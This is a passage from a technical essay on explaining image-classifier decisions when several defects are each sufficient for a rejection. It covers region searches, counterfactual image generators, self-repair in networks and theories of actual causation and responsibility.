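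Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, built regions up instead. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and blacked out all but a few. Starting from the patches that a heatmap ranked highest, their search added one patch at a time and kept the most promising sets at each step. It stopped when a set reached at least 90% of the network's confidence on the whole photograph. They tested VGG on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the picture.

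The paper reports two incompatible results for how many separate regions a photograph has. In one table, the widest search finds an average of 1.87 regions that share no patches, and the most common number is two. In another, the same search finds one region in 79% of photographs, two in 15%, and three or four in 3%, an average of about 1.2. The paper's conclusion that photographs have two such regions on average matches only the first table.

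Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from seeing several regions. They arranged the regions in a diagram called a structured attention graph. Each sufficient region is at the top of a branch, and below it are copies with one patch deleted, each marked with the network's remaining confidence. Sixty students saw either this graph or one of two kinds of heatmap, then predicted which of two partly covered photographs the network would classify more confidently. Students with the graph got an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions right, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those with the heatmaps and 5 expected from guessing.

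Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. They scored lower when they saw only the sufficient regions, without the copies below them, and when they could not click to highlight the relevant parts. The advantage over heatmaps may therefore come as much from the measured confidences as from the number of regions.

Fixed grids limit the shapes a search can find. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, which doesn't use a fixed grid. ReX ranks pixels by their estimated influence on the label, then adds them to a blank picture in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. The resulting regions cover 3% to 5% of the picture on average.

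MultEX, the program for finding several regions, uses the same kind of ranking. It reveals only the pixels inside a randomly placed circle, and enlarges or moves the circle until the classifier gives the original label again. It then removes the pixels not needed for that label. It repeats this from many starting points, then selects as many non-overlapping regions as it can.

Chockler and colleagues compared MultEX with structured attention graphs on ResNet50, using three collections of photographs. The table shows the share of photographs in which each method found at least two non-overlapping regions.

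| Collection | MultEX, at least 90% of original confidence | Structured attention graphs, same level | MultEX, same label at any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (3,923 photographs) | 48% | 30% | 92% |
| Pascal VOC (1,449) | 36% | 21% | 80% |
| ECSSD (1,000) | 45% | 27% | 84% |

The 48% for ImageNet represents 1,871 photographs. Unlike CLEAR Image, MultEX runs the classifier on every region it reports, so these regions are sufficient with the infill used, though it can miss others. The first two columns used the same network and photographs, so the gap between them shows how much the search matters. MultEX's regions were also smaller, at about 8% of the picture compared with 14%, so more of them fit without overlapping.

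Finding a second sufficient region can also reveal a mistake that the first one doesn't show. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient regions. Two included part of the racket. The third showed part of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident in the label "racket" from the shorts than from either piece of the racket. A program that reported only one region could easily have shown a piece of the racket and given the impression that nothing was wrong.

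### Differences between networks

Jiang and colleagues applied the grid search to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, hiding patches by blurring them. They distinguish two ways a network can still classify a partly hidden object. A disjunctive network is confident when any one of several small combinations of patches is visible. A compositional network builds its confidence from many patches together, so hiding one lowers it only a little.

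To measure how gradually the network loses confidence, the researchers deleted patches from each sufficient region in every order, stopping when confidence fell below half the original. They then counted the partial regions that kept confidence above half. A compositional network should have many such regions.

| Type of network | Sufficient regions per photograph | Patches per region | Partial regions with at least half the confidence |
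|---|---|---|---|
| older convolutional networks | 6.8–6.9 | 7.2–7.3 | 297–330 |
| ResNet50 with newer training methods | 9.5–11.0 | 5.9–6.4 | 332–592 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| transformers | 7.2–9.0 | 7.5–8.8 | 2,408–7,268 |
| transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.1–12.6 | 5.5–5.9 | 254–468 |

The convolutional networks were mostly disjunctive and the transformers mostly compositional, but transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network behaved like that network. ConvNeXt had many sufficient regions and many partial ones. These are averages, and Jiang and colleagues note that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photograph.

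The regions in this table can overlap, so the counts are much higher than MultEX's. If any two of four patches are enough for a label, there are six sufficient regions, but no more than two of them can be separate. A network with twelve sufficient regions per photograph may therefore have only a few independent ways to reach its label.

The researchers expected the difference between the two types to come from the transformers' attention mechanism, or from how much of the image each unit covers. When they rebuilt ConvNeXt and Swin, one of the transformers, so that each unit covered less of the image, the number of partial regions fell by about 40%, but changing the normalisation had a larger effect.

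Normalisation rescales the values passing between layers to keep them in a steady range. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, rescales each channel (the output of one pattern detector) separately. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales the channels together. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the number of partial regions by a further 78% in both networks, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. With batch normalisation, a few channels had much larger values than the rest, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that these channels dominate the prediction.

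They conclude that batch normalisation makes networks more disjunctive, with more combinations of fewer patches. Their ConvNeXt results support only part of this. The average number of sufficient regions was 9.31 with either kind of normalisation, and the size of the regions hardly changed. The average was lower, at 6.60, with group normalisation, a third kind that rescales channels in groups. The choice of normalisation clearly affects how suddenly a network loses confidence when evidence disappears, but its effect on the number of sufficient causes is less clear.

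Two inspection networks with the same accuracy could therefore respond differently to the same edits. If the network is compositional, infilling part of a scratch would probably lower the score noticeably, which helps a step-by-step search. The score of a disjunctive network may barely change until the edits have removed the last sufficient combination.

### Thresholds, infills and segments

The threshold makes the largest difference in the MultEX results. The share of ImageNet photographs with several regions rises from 48% to 92% when a region only has to get the same label, however low the confidence. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a label can win with a low probability. The network's confidence in the tennis player's shorts was only 0.25. In a classifier with two classes, the winning label has a probability of at least 0.5, and a defect has to outweigh all the clean metal around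 it. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often inspection classifiers have several sufficient causes.

A threshold of 90% of the original confidence also varies between photographs. If the network's confidence in the whole photograph is 0.99, a region has to reach 0.89. If it is only 0.5, a region has to reach 0.45, which in a two-class system would mean that the network chose the other class.

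The counts also depend on what fills the hidden patches. When Shitole and colleagues blurred the patches instead of blacking them out, smaller regions were enough for more of the photographs. They suggest that black patches create false edges that lower the network's confidence. But blurring also preserves a bird's colours, so the supposedly hidden part of the photograph may still influence the network's decision.

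Jiang and colleagues found that the infill could change which network had more sufficient regions. With blurred patches, ConvNeXt averaged 10.3 and Swin 8.9. With uniform grey patches, ConvNeXt averaged 9.4 and Swin 10.0. Switching from blurred to grey patches also reduced Swin's partial regions from 7,268 to 1,374. Among the networks tested with both infills, excluding ConvNeXt, the transformers without convolutional teachers had the most partial regions with either infill, but the counts depend on the infill as well as the network.

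How an image is divided into segments determines which causes can count as separate. A patch in a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, so two pinholes in the same patch would count as one cause. A long scratch that crosses six patches might count as several causes if each piece is enough for rejection, or as one if rejection requires most of its length. The rule against overlap also prevents two defects that share a patch from belonging to separate regions, even if each defect alone is enough for rejection.

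### From object parts to separate defects

Counts from everyday photographs, even accurate ones, would be weak evidence about defects. A network learns to recognise a bird from its head or its body partly because its training pictures include birds that are cropped or half hidden. Jiang and colleagues' ResNet50s trained with newer methods, which alter the training pictures more heavily, had 9.5 to 11.0 sufficient regions, compared with 6.8 for the older version. Cropping a photograph of a scratched and dented part may teach a network to recognise either half of the scratch. It teaches the network about the dent only if some crops leave out the scratch and are still labelled "reject".

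The share of images with several relevant features also limits how many decisions can have several sufficient causes. Nearly every photograph of a bird shows several parts of the bird, so nearly every one could have several sufficient regions. If only 5% of rejected metal parts have more than one defect, at most 5% of rejections can have two separate defects as sufficient causes. Within that 5%, the rate might be close to 100% for a classifier trained on many parts with a single defect, and close to zero for one that detects only scratches.

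For a factory, the useful figure is therefore how often parts with several defects have more than one sufficient cause, measured with isolation tests. White and colleagues had most of the material for a medical version of this test. A hospital doctor had marked the areas of effusion in their X-rays, but they used the marks only to score heatmaps. Where the doctor marked more than one area, they could have restored each area separately to the healthy version and run the classifier. That would have shown how often separate areas of fluid are each sufficient, without relying on the fitted equation or the program's choice of segments.

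## Was the second cause at work before the first was removed?

When the engineer replaced the scratch with clean metal, the classifier rejected the part again and the heatmap moved to the dent. The dent may have been contributing to the rejection all along, but there are two other possible explanations. The edit may have created the evidence behind the second rejection, for instance by leaving a smear beside a harmless dent. Or the dent may have been an inactive backup that affected the score only once the scratch was gone. A backup dent needs repair even though it did not affect the original decision, whereas a smear only requires a better edit.

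### Edits that create a cause or hide one

Suppose a scratch adds 9 points to a part's score, a shallow dent adds 4, and a clean part scores −5 as before. With only the dent, the part scores −1, so the classifier should accept it. But if the infill that replaces the scratch leaves a smear that lengthens the dent's shadow and adds 2 points, the score is 1 and the classifier rejects the part. The heatmap marks the dent, which now looks like a second sufficient cause. A black patch is less likely to cause this mistake, because the heatmap would probably mark the patch instead.

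An edit can also change the verdict without removing anything visible. An adversarial edit makes tiny changes to many pixels, each chosen to push the score in the same direction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and the score changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in any of them. Shifting every number by 0.002, about half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, could then lower the score by about 30 points, which is more than enough to get the part with all three defects accepted without removing any of them.

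A search that mixes visible and invisible changes is even more misleading. It might erase the scratch, which lowers the additive score from 17 to 8, and remove the remaining 8 points with invisible changes. The engineer would see an accepted photograph with no scratch and would conclude that the scratch was the only cause.

### Generators that remove several defects at once

Generative models keep edits realistic, but they may also remove defects that did not affect the classifier's decision. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, edited photographs of the back of the eye. Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, appears in these photographs as small bleeds and other lesions, and one photograph can contain many.

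The researchers used a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They added noise to the original photograph only up to the halfway point, then ran the model to remove it. At each step, the model moved the picture towards a realistic retina, the classifier's gradient moved it towards the chosen class, and a penalty kept it close to the original.

When an ordinary classifier supplied the gradient, edits meant to add the disease produced lesions that were hardly noticeable, but edits meant to remove it still removed lesions. The generator apparently did much of the removal itself, perhaps because it smooths the picture. If such an edit erases ten lesions and the classification changes to "healthy", the classifier may have relied on all ten or on only one.

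The researchers got better results with an adversarially robust classifier, trained to give similar outputs for a photograph and an adversarially altered copy. Its gradients produced clearly visible lesions that resembled real ones. But it was less accurate than the ordinary classifier (90.0% versus 92.4%). The final method therefore combined the two, keeping the robust classifier's gradient within a fixed angle of the ordinary one's. This makes the edits easier to interpret, but they depend partly on what the robust classifier has learned.

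The strength of the penalty also matters. At the strongest setting reported, 27 of 100 diseased eyes kept their diseased label after editing, while only 3 of 73 healthy eyes kept their healthy label. Masking would produce such a difference, because an edit can make an eye look diseased by adding one sufficient lesion but must remove every such lesion to make it look healthy. The study did not test this explanation, and the size of the lesions in severe cases may account for much of the difference.

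Weakening the penalty reduced the 27 to 6. At a still weaker setting, the lesions disappeared completely in most cases, but the model also redrew many of the blood vessels. At the setting the researchers chose, traces of lesions remained in some severe cases. In scans of the retina's layers, the generator filled in cavities but did not restore the tissue's normal thickness. Leftovers like these could leave the classifier's decision unchanged and be mistaken for a second cause.

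Viewers may not notice how much an edit has changed. When eye doctors and AI researchers had to pick the generated photograph from a set of three, they were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. An older method covered lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels, and the doctors picked out its pictures about 90% of the time.

### Confining the edit to a region

Allowing edits only inside a chosen region can limit unwanted changes. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an earlier method, without this limit, changed a classifier's label for a photograph from "jay" to "bulbul". The method altered the bird's head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the result which change had mattered.

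The method edits a chosen region of a picture and leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. It uses the classifier's gradient to guide a generator trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The user can draw the region, or a program can choose it by dividing a heatmap into small squares and taking those with the highest totals. The table shows how often the edits produced the intended label for three pairs of animals.

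| Region the method could edit | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest 10% of the heatmap | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| the whole animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| random shape, 10–20% of the picture | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| random shape, 20–30% of the picture | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Sobieski and colleagues present the results for random shapes as evidence that the method is versatile, but the results are also a reason for caution when using it to look for causes. Although many of the shapes must have covered part of the animal, it is unlikely that nearly all of them covered something necessary for the original label. The generator can add evidence for the new label in whatever space it has. In one example, giving a cat a tiger's colouring on either its paws or its snout was enough to change the label to "tiger", but that does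 not show that the original paws or snout had been necessary for the label "cat".

The region constraint therefore shows where the decisive change occurred, but not whether the original content there was a cause. To test the scratch, the engineer should fill its region with clean metal without using the classifier to guide the fill, and only then run the classifier on the edited image.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets the editable region change as the edit proceeds. At each step, it finds the pixels to which the classifier is currently most sensitive, usually the top 5% or 10%, and edits only those pixels and their immediate surroundings. On photographs of faces, the edits changed the classifier's decision about smiling in every case. A version with no region constraint did too, but it changed an average of 5.7 facial attributes per picture, compared with 2.8 for the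 full method. The full method's pictures were also much closer to real ones on a standard statistical measure, although leaving most pixels unchanged automatically improves that score.

This method could have trouble with several separate defects. According to its equations, each step restores the original picture, with added noise, everywhere outside the current region, so if the region moved from the scratch to the dent once the scratch had faded, the scratch would come back. The method could get the metal part accepted only if one region covered all three defects at the end. Guo and colleagues did not test such a case. They note that the gradients used to choose the region can be noisy when there are many classes.

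*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* creates counterfactuals without a generator. It starts with an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased, along with a minimal sufficient region of that image. It then shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy image towards the brightness values in that region, and enlarges the patch if the classification does not change. Using its larger type of region, which is both necessary and sufficient, the method changed the classification of 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images within the distance limits the researchers highlight.

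The generators used for comparison often needed much larger changes. One made edited images so similar that it seemed to have learned a single transformation for all of them, and another replaced some images with pictures of what looked like a different sample.

The new method adds evidence of disease, so its success rates don't measure how well it would remove a defect. It also transfers brightness values but not their arrangement, so the result may look nothing like a lesion. The researchers accept this because they want to know what the classifier responds to, even if no doctor would call it disease. Their program can find several sufficient regions in one image, but they report that none of their datasets contained such images.

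### Preemption and overdetermination

Even a perfect edit does not show whether the dent was already an active second cause (overdetermination) or an inactive backup (preemption). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the difference with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Both rocks may hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, or Suzy's may break it before Billy's arrives.

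The bottle breaks in both cases, and it also breaks if either child stays at home, so someone has to observe how it broke to tell the cases apart. Likewise, the verdict "reject" doesn't show whether the score follows the additive rule or the maximum rule, because under both rules the verdict stays the same when the engineer removes only the scratch or only the dent.

The raw score can separate these two rules, as the earlier scoring examples showed, but it cannot separate every such pair. In the network that caps the total value of the defects at 6, the score is 1 whenever the part has at least one of the three defects. Another network might use the dent's signal only when there is no scratch, use the stain's only when there is neither a scratch nor a dent, and add 6 points for whichever signal it uses. It would give the same score as the capped network for every combination of defects. When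 the part has both a scratch and a dent, the dent is active only in the capped network, but no series of complete removals can show which network the engineer has.

### Redundant causes inside a network

Mueller is mainly concerned with researchers who study the parts of a network. They often test a component, such as a single neuron, by replacing its output with another value and measuring how the network's output changes. This method, called ablation, amounts to a but-for test on the component.

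Testing neurons one at a time can miss redundant causes. The neurons in a layer act at the same time, and some probably have similar effects. If two of them can each raise a third almost to its maximum, removing either one makes little difference, so neither appears to matter when tested individually. The error is systematic, so more single-neuron tests won't correct it. It may also distort the overall picture of the network, since some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others.

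Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and see whether others take over. With overdetermination, they have no obvious place to start and may have to search over sets of components. Another suggestion is to test in both directions, removing a component's signal when it is active and inserting it when it is not. The isolation test similarly inserts a dent into a picture of clean metal.

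One objection is that networks produce continuous scores, so even a partial cause should have some measurable effect. Mueller replies that the effect may be very small, and that researchers usually discard effects below some cut-off. But Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, which makes each of them detectable. Single ablations could therefore miss some causes, but the argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

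### Backup components in language models

The best-known example of a backup comes from GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. The correct next word after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model's prediction of this word depends on several attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Three of them, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate these three, other heads take over much of this function.

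*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's raw score for "Mary" was 2.57 points higher than its score for the competing name, and that ablating the three name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so these heads were already partly active before the ablation, although researchers call them dormant.

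In 2023, other researchers found similar behaviour elsewhere and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The general term is self-repair. Researchers later traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals when one disappears.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The eight backups ranked above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model and 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so damage alone evidently does not bring out these backups.

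The same comparison applies to defects. Under the additive rule, removing the dent lowers the score by 7 whether or not the other defects are present, so its effect does not grow. Under the maximum rule, the effect grows from 0 to 7 once the scratch and the stain are gone. In the capped network, it grows from 0 to 6, although the dent was active all along. Growth in the dent's effect therefore shows that the defects compete, but not whether the dent was inactive before the others were removed.

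In another, more direct test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the backups fixed would have made no difference if they had already been contributing fully, so part of the repair came from a response that began only after the removal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They argue that many of them are counterweights, which push against the main component while it is working and stop pushing when its signal disappears. They express a component's contribution as

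E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is fully reversed. "Own" is the contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed number, negative for a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the unedited model and +1 when the signal is neutral. Someone who tested only those two points could easily think that a backup had switched on.

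They tested this on four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. But they had selected components associated with words for truth and falsehood, and the relationship was linear only within the signal's normal range.

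Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits either a counterweight or a switch. Under the counterweight theory, the network's response to the dent in the metal part might have been lowering the score for "reject" while the scratch was present.

### Evidence from vision models

There is less evidence about self-repair in networks that process images. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed blocks (groups of layers) from a vision model, singly, in pairs and in larger groups, and compared each removal with random disturbances of the same size in the same place. The remaining blocks partly compensated for the loss, and the amount depended on what the missing block had computed, not simply on the size of the disturbance.

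*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promote the answer from training. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 heads changed the answer, removing only one never did. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

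Checking only the answers would have missed most of these heads in Qwen-VL. But removing individual heads lowered the margin for the answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so they were contributing before the others were removed. This supports Mueller's concession that effects inside networks usually add up, and gives the engineer a good reason to record raw scores.

Neither study involved pictures with several defects. Both also removed parts of the network, whereas the engineer edits only the picture. A network with no backup for its scratch detector could still reject the part because of the dent, using a separate detector that was working all along.

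### Testing the edit

The simplest control is to apply the same infill to several regions of undamaged metal, each the size of the scratch, and measure how far the score rises. If the score after removing the scratch is 8 and the patches on clean metal add at most 0.5, an ordinary patch effect cannot explain the second rejection. It is best to do this on a clean part as well as on the original photograph, because saturation there could hide the added points. The control does not rule out problems that occur only at a defect, such as a leftover rim or a smear that runs into the dent. Copying clean metal onto clean metal is also easier than repairing a scratch.

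Comparing several kinds of infill can expose some of these problems. If the classifier still rejects the part whether the patch is black, blurred, borrowed or generated, and the heatmap marks the dent each time, a fault specific to one kind of patch is unlikely to explain the result. The patches may still share a fault, for example if the engineer used the same outline for all of them and it left the end of the scratch uncovered.

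When different infills give different results, those results alone do not show which infill to trust. Ablation has the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions than giving the same neurons values from other inputs. Mueller considers zero a poor choice unless it is the component's normal resting value. An average can also be a poor choice, because it may be a state that never occurs in the network. For example, if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is the centre. A grey patch made from the average colour of the training photographs may be just as unnatural.

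The isolation test can show that the dent is enough without help from a smear if the clean background comes from a different edit or a photograph of an undamaged part. Pasting in the dent may create a visible seam, so the engineer should also paste in a piece of clean metal with the same outline. Passing the test does not show that the dent was active in the original photograph.

### Testing for a backup

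The engineer can check whether the dent was contributing to the original decision by examining the network's internal signals while it processes the unedited photograph. This requires access to the network and a way to identify the signals that represent dents. If the internal signals are the same with and without the dent, the dent was not contributing.

A response is harder to interpret, because the signal may not reach the verdict. Under the maximum rule, the dent produces its full 7 points at the detector, but the next step passes on only the scratch's 9. With max pooling, the engineer can check this by looking at which location produced the highest value. If that location is on the scratch, pooling did not pass on the dent's weaker match for the same filter. The dent could still have influenced the verdict through another filter.

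Measurements of the intact network cannot reveal every backup. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and effect when removed. They differ only after the main component is gone. This hardly matters for the original decision, since neither component was contributing, but it matters for predicting what will happen after the scratch is repaired.

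An engineer could adapt the freezing test to photographs by removing the scratch while holding the dent's signal at its original value. The signal has to be measured after the point where the defects compete. Under the additive rule, the dent was already contributing 7 points there, so holding it at that level leaves the score at 8 and the classifier rejects the part. Under the maximum rule, neither the dent nor the stain was contributing anything, so holding both at zero gives a score of −5 and the classifier accepts the part. If the engineer froze the dent's signal at the detector instead, freezing would not change the result under either rule, and a backup would look like an active cause. In a real network, the signals may be too mixed to hold one defect's contribution fixed without affecting the others.

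Planted defects can show whether these tests work. Mueller recommends building small networks with built-in overdetermination and preemption. For the metal parts, one network could add the values of an artificial scratch and dent while another used only the larger, and a good test should distinguish the two networks. The planted disease in the brain-scan study could not be used this way because both of its changes were in the same region. Success with planted defects makes a test more credible, but it does not show that the factory's network combines real scratches and dents in the same way.

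## Was the flagged defect the reason for the decision?

Suppose the engineer's tests show that the classifier accepts the clean photograph, that no smear caused the rejection, and that the scratch, the dent and the stain are each enough on their own for a rejection. The factory still has to tell the supplier why it rejected the part, and its inspection software prints "rejected because of the scratch". Whether that is true depends on what the supplier takes it to mean.

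### Four meanings of "because of the scratch"

The sentence could mean any of the following:

1. The part had a scratch, and the classifier detected it.
2. The scratch would have been enough for a rejection without the other defects.
3. The part would have passed without the scratch.
4. The scratch was the only reason for the rejection.

Only the first two are true of this part. A supplier deciding whether to polish out the scratch will probably assume, wrongly, that the part would have passed without it.

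The table compares the part with three others. The classifier detects the scratch on all four.

| The classifier rejects the part because of | Scratch would have been enough | Part would have passed without it | Scratch was the only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| the scratch | yes | yes | yes |
| any one of the scratch, the dent and the stain | yes | no | no |
| the scratch and the stain together | no | yes | no |
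| the dent (the scratch is too faint to matter) | no | no | no |

If adding a defect never gets a part accepted, an engineer can use two edited photographs to show that a scratch was the only reason for a rejection. The classifier must accept the part when only the scratch is removed, and reject it when the scratch is the only defect left. The first result shows that the scratch is necessary, so by the duality it belongs to every sufficient set of defects. The second shows that the scratch is sufficient alone, so any larger set contains something unnecessary.

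None of these claims settles whether a defect was raising the score in the original photograph or was only a backup.

### Is the scratch a cause?

The main theories of causation agree when a part has only one defect, but they differ on whether the scratch caused the classifier's decision when the dent or the stain alone would also have been sufficient.

| Theory | What it requires of a cause | Verdict on the scratch |
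|---|---|---|
| Lewis's counterfactual dependence | the effect would not have happened without it | not a cause |
| Mackie's INUS condition | it is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition | an INUS condition |
| Wright's NESS test | it is a necessary element of a sufficient set | a cause |
| original Halpern-Pearl definition | it makes the difference in some altered version of the situation | a cause |
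| modified Halpern-Pearl definition | it makes the difference while other facts stay as they were | part of a cause |

The philosopher David Lewis held that a cause is connected to its effect by a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. No such chain connects the scratch to the rejection, because the rejection doesn't depend on the scratch or on any signal it produces in the network. The rejection depends only on the three defects taken together. Lewis left symmetrical cases like this one out of his 1973 paper on causation because he had no firm intuitions about them.

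An INUS condition, in J. L. Mackie's term, is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The scratch alone is not sufficient for rejection, because the camera and the lights also have to work. Together they are sufficient, but the camera and the lights without the scratch are not. The dent and the stain are INUS conditions for the same reason. But Mackie's 1965 analysis of causation also requires that no other sufficient condition was present on that occasion, so by his standard none of the three defects caused the rejection.

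Richard Wright's NESS test, which comes from legal theory, has no such clause, so all three defects pass. The original definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gives the same answer because it allows us to imagine the part without the dent and the stain, and in that situation the scratch decides the verdict. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with that definition, and all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered meet them.

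Halpern's modified definition has three requirements. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Changing the candidate must prevent the outcome, and we may hold other facts fixed during that change only as they actually were. Finally, no smaller set of changes may prevent the outcome. Under this definition, holding the dent fixed means leaving it on the part, so removing only the scratch doesn't change the decision. Removing any two defects doesn't change it either. The cause is all the defects together, as it was for the three arsonists, and the scratch is part of that cause.

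This disagreement is smaller than it looks. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original one, and remarks that in everyday speech people often use "cause" for what the modified definition treats as part of a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) calls each arsonist an actual cause of the fire.

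The theories differ more seriously over a faint stain beside a deep dent. In Dyrkolbotn's matching variant of the poisoning case, Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one. On his reading, the NESS test and the modified definition count only Julie as a cause, while the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count Jane too. But the modified definition also counts Jane if the least Julie could have given was half a dose, because Bob would then have survived only if both women had given less. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason for Jane's status as a cause to depend on Julie's options.

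When a test edits the image, the cause it identifies depends on how completely the infill removes each defect. Suppose the dent adds 8 points, the stain adds 3, and a clean part scores −5. Infilling the dent completely lowers the score from 6 to −2 and the classifier accepts the part, so the dent is the whole cause. If the infill only makes the dent half as deep, the score falls to 2 and the classifier still rejects the part. Removing the stain as well lowers the score to −1, and the classifier accepts the part. The stain then counts as part of the cause only because the infill didn't fully remove the dent.

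Causes and explanations also differ in this framework. Under the definition Chockler and Halpern use, a fact explains an outcome if it is part of a cause, guarantees the outcome in every situation under consideration, and contains nothing unnecessary. In their example, three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, and each vote explains the win on its own. They reject a competing definition that would count only the three votes together as an explanation. By the same reasoning, "it had a scratch" is a complete explanation of the rejection. But the scratch is only part of the cause, so the supplier would be wrong to conclude that polishing it out will help.

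### One third of the responsibility

Some theories replace the yes-or-no question with a number. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that each voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Their degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one becomes decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch sides before one voter can decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. At 6–5 every winning vote is decisive, and each has a responsibility of 1. For each of the three sufficient defects, k is 2, because the other two must go first, and the result is the same one third that Bertossi's adapted score gave.

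The scratch's responsibility of one third is easy to misread as its share of the score or as the chance that repairing it alone will get the part accepted. Its share is 9 of the 22 points that the defects add under the additive rule, or about 41%, and the chance is zero. A fourth sufficient defect would lower the scratch's responsibility to one quarter without any change to the scratch itself. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, but people judging responsibility for a vote are not deciding what to repair.

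The measure can also assign some responsibility to the faint stain. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters, one who controls 8 votes and one who controls 3. The block of 8 is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. The block of 3 has a responsibility of 1/2, because it would be decisive if the other voter split the 8 votes evenly. Likewise, the stain beside the deep dent has a responsibility of 1/2 if a dent half as deep is one of the possibilities.

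Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages responsibility over the situations that a person thinks possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An engineer can average in the same way before testing a part. Suppose the classifier is equally likely to respond only to scratches or to any of the three defects. The scratch's responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so the average is 2/3. If the classifier still rejects the part without the scratch, the engineer can rule out the first case, and the average falls to 1/3.

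### The case for three full causes

Many philosophers would object to dividing up the cause. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) cites Jonathan Schaffer for the view that each overdetermining event is a cause. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) starts from the same view.

One argument for it is that, under the additive rule, the scratch adds 9 points whether or not the part has other defects, and those points would have been enough for rejection. If the scratch is a full cause of rejection on a part with no other damage, a stain elsewhere on the metal seems a poor reason to say it is no longer one. It is also odd to say that the three defects caused the rejection together if none of them caused it individually.

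This argument is weaker under the maximum rule, because the dent and the stain add nothing while the scratch is present. Someone could still call all three defects sufficient, but would need a different argument for calling the dent a cause of the original verdict.

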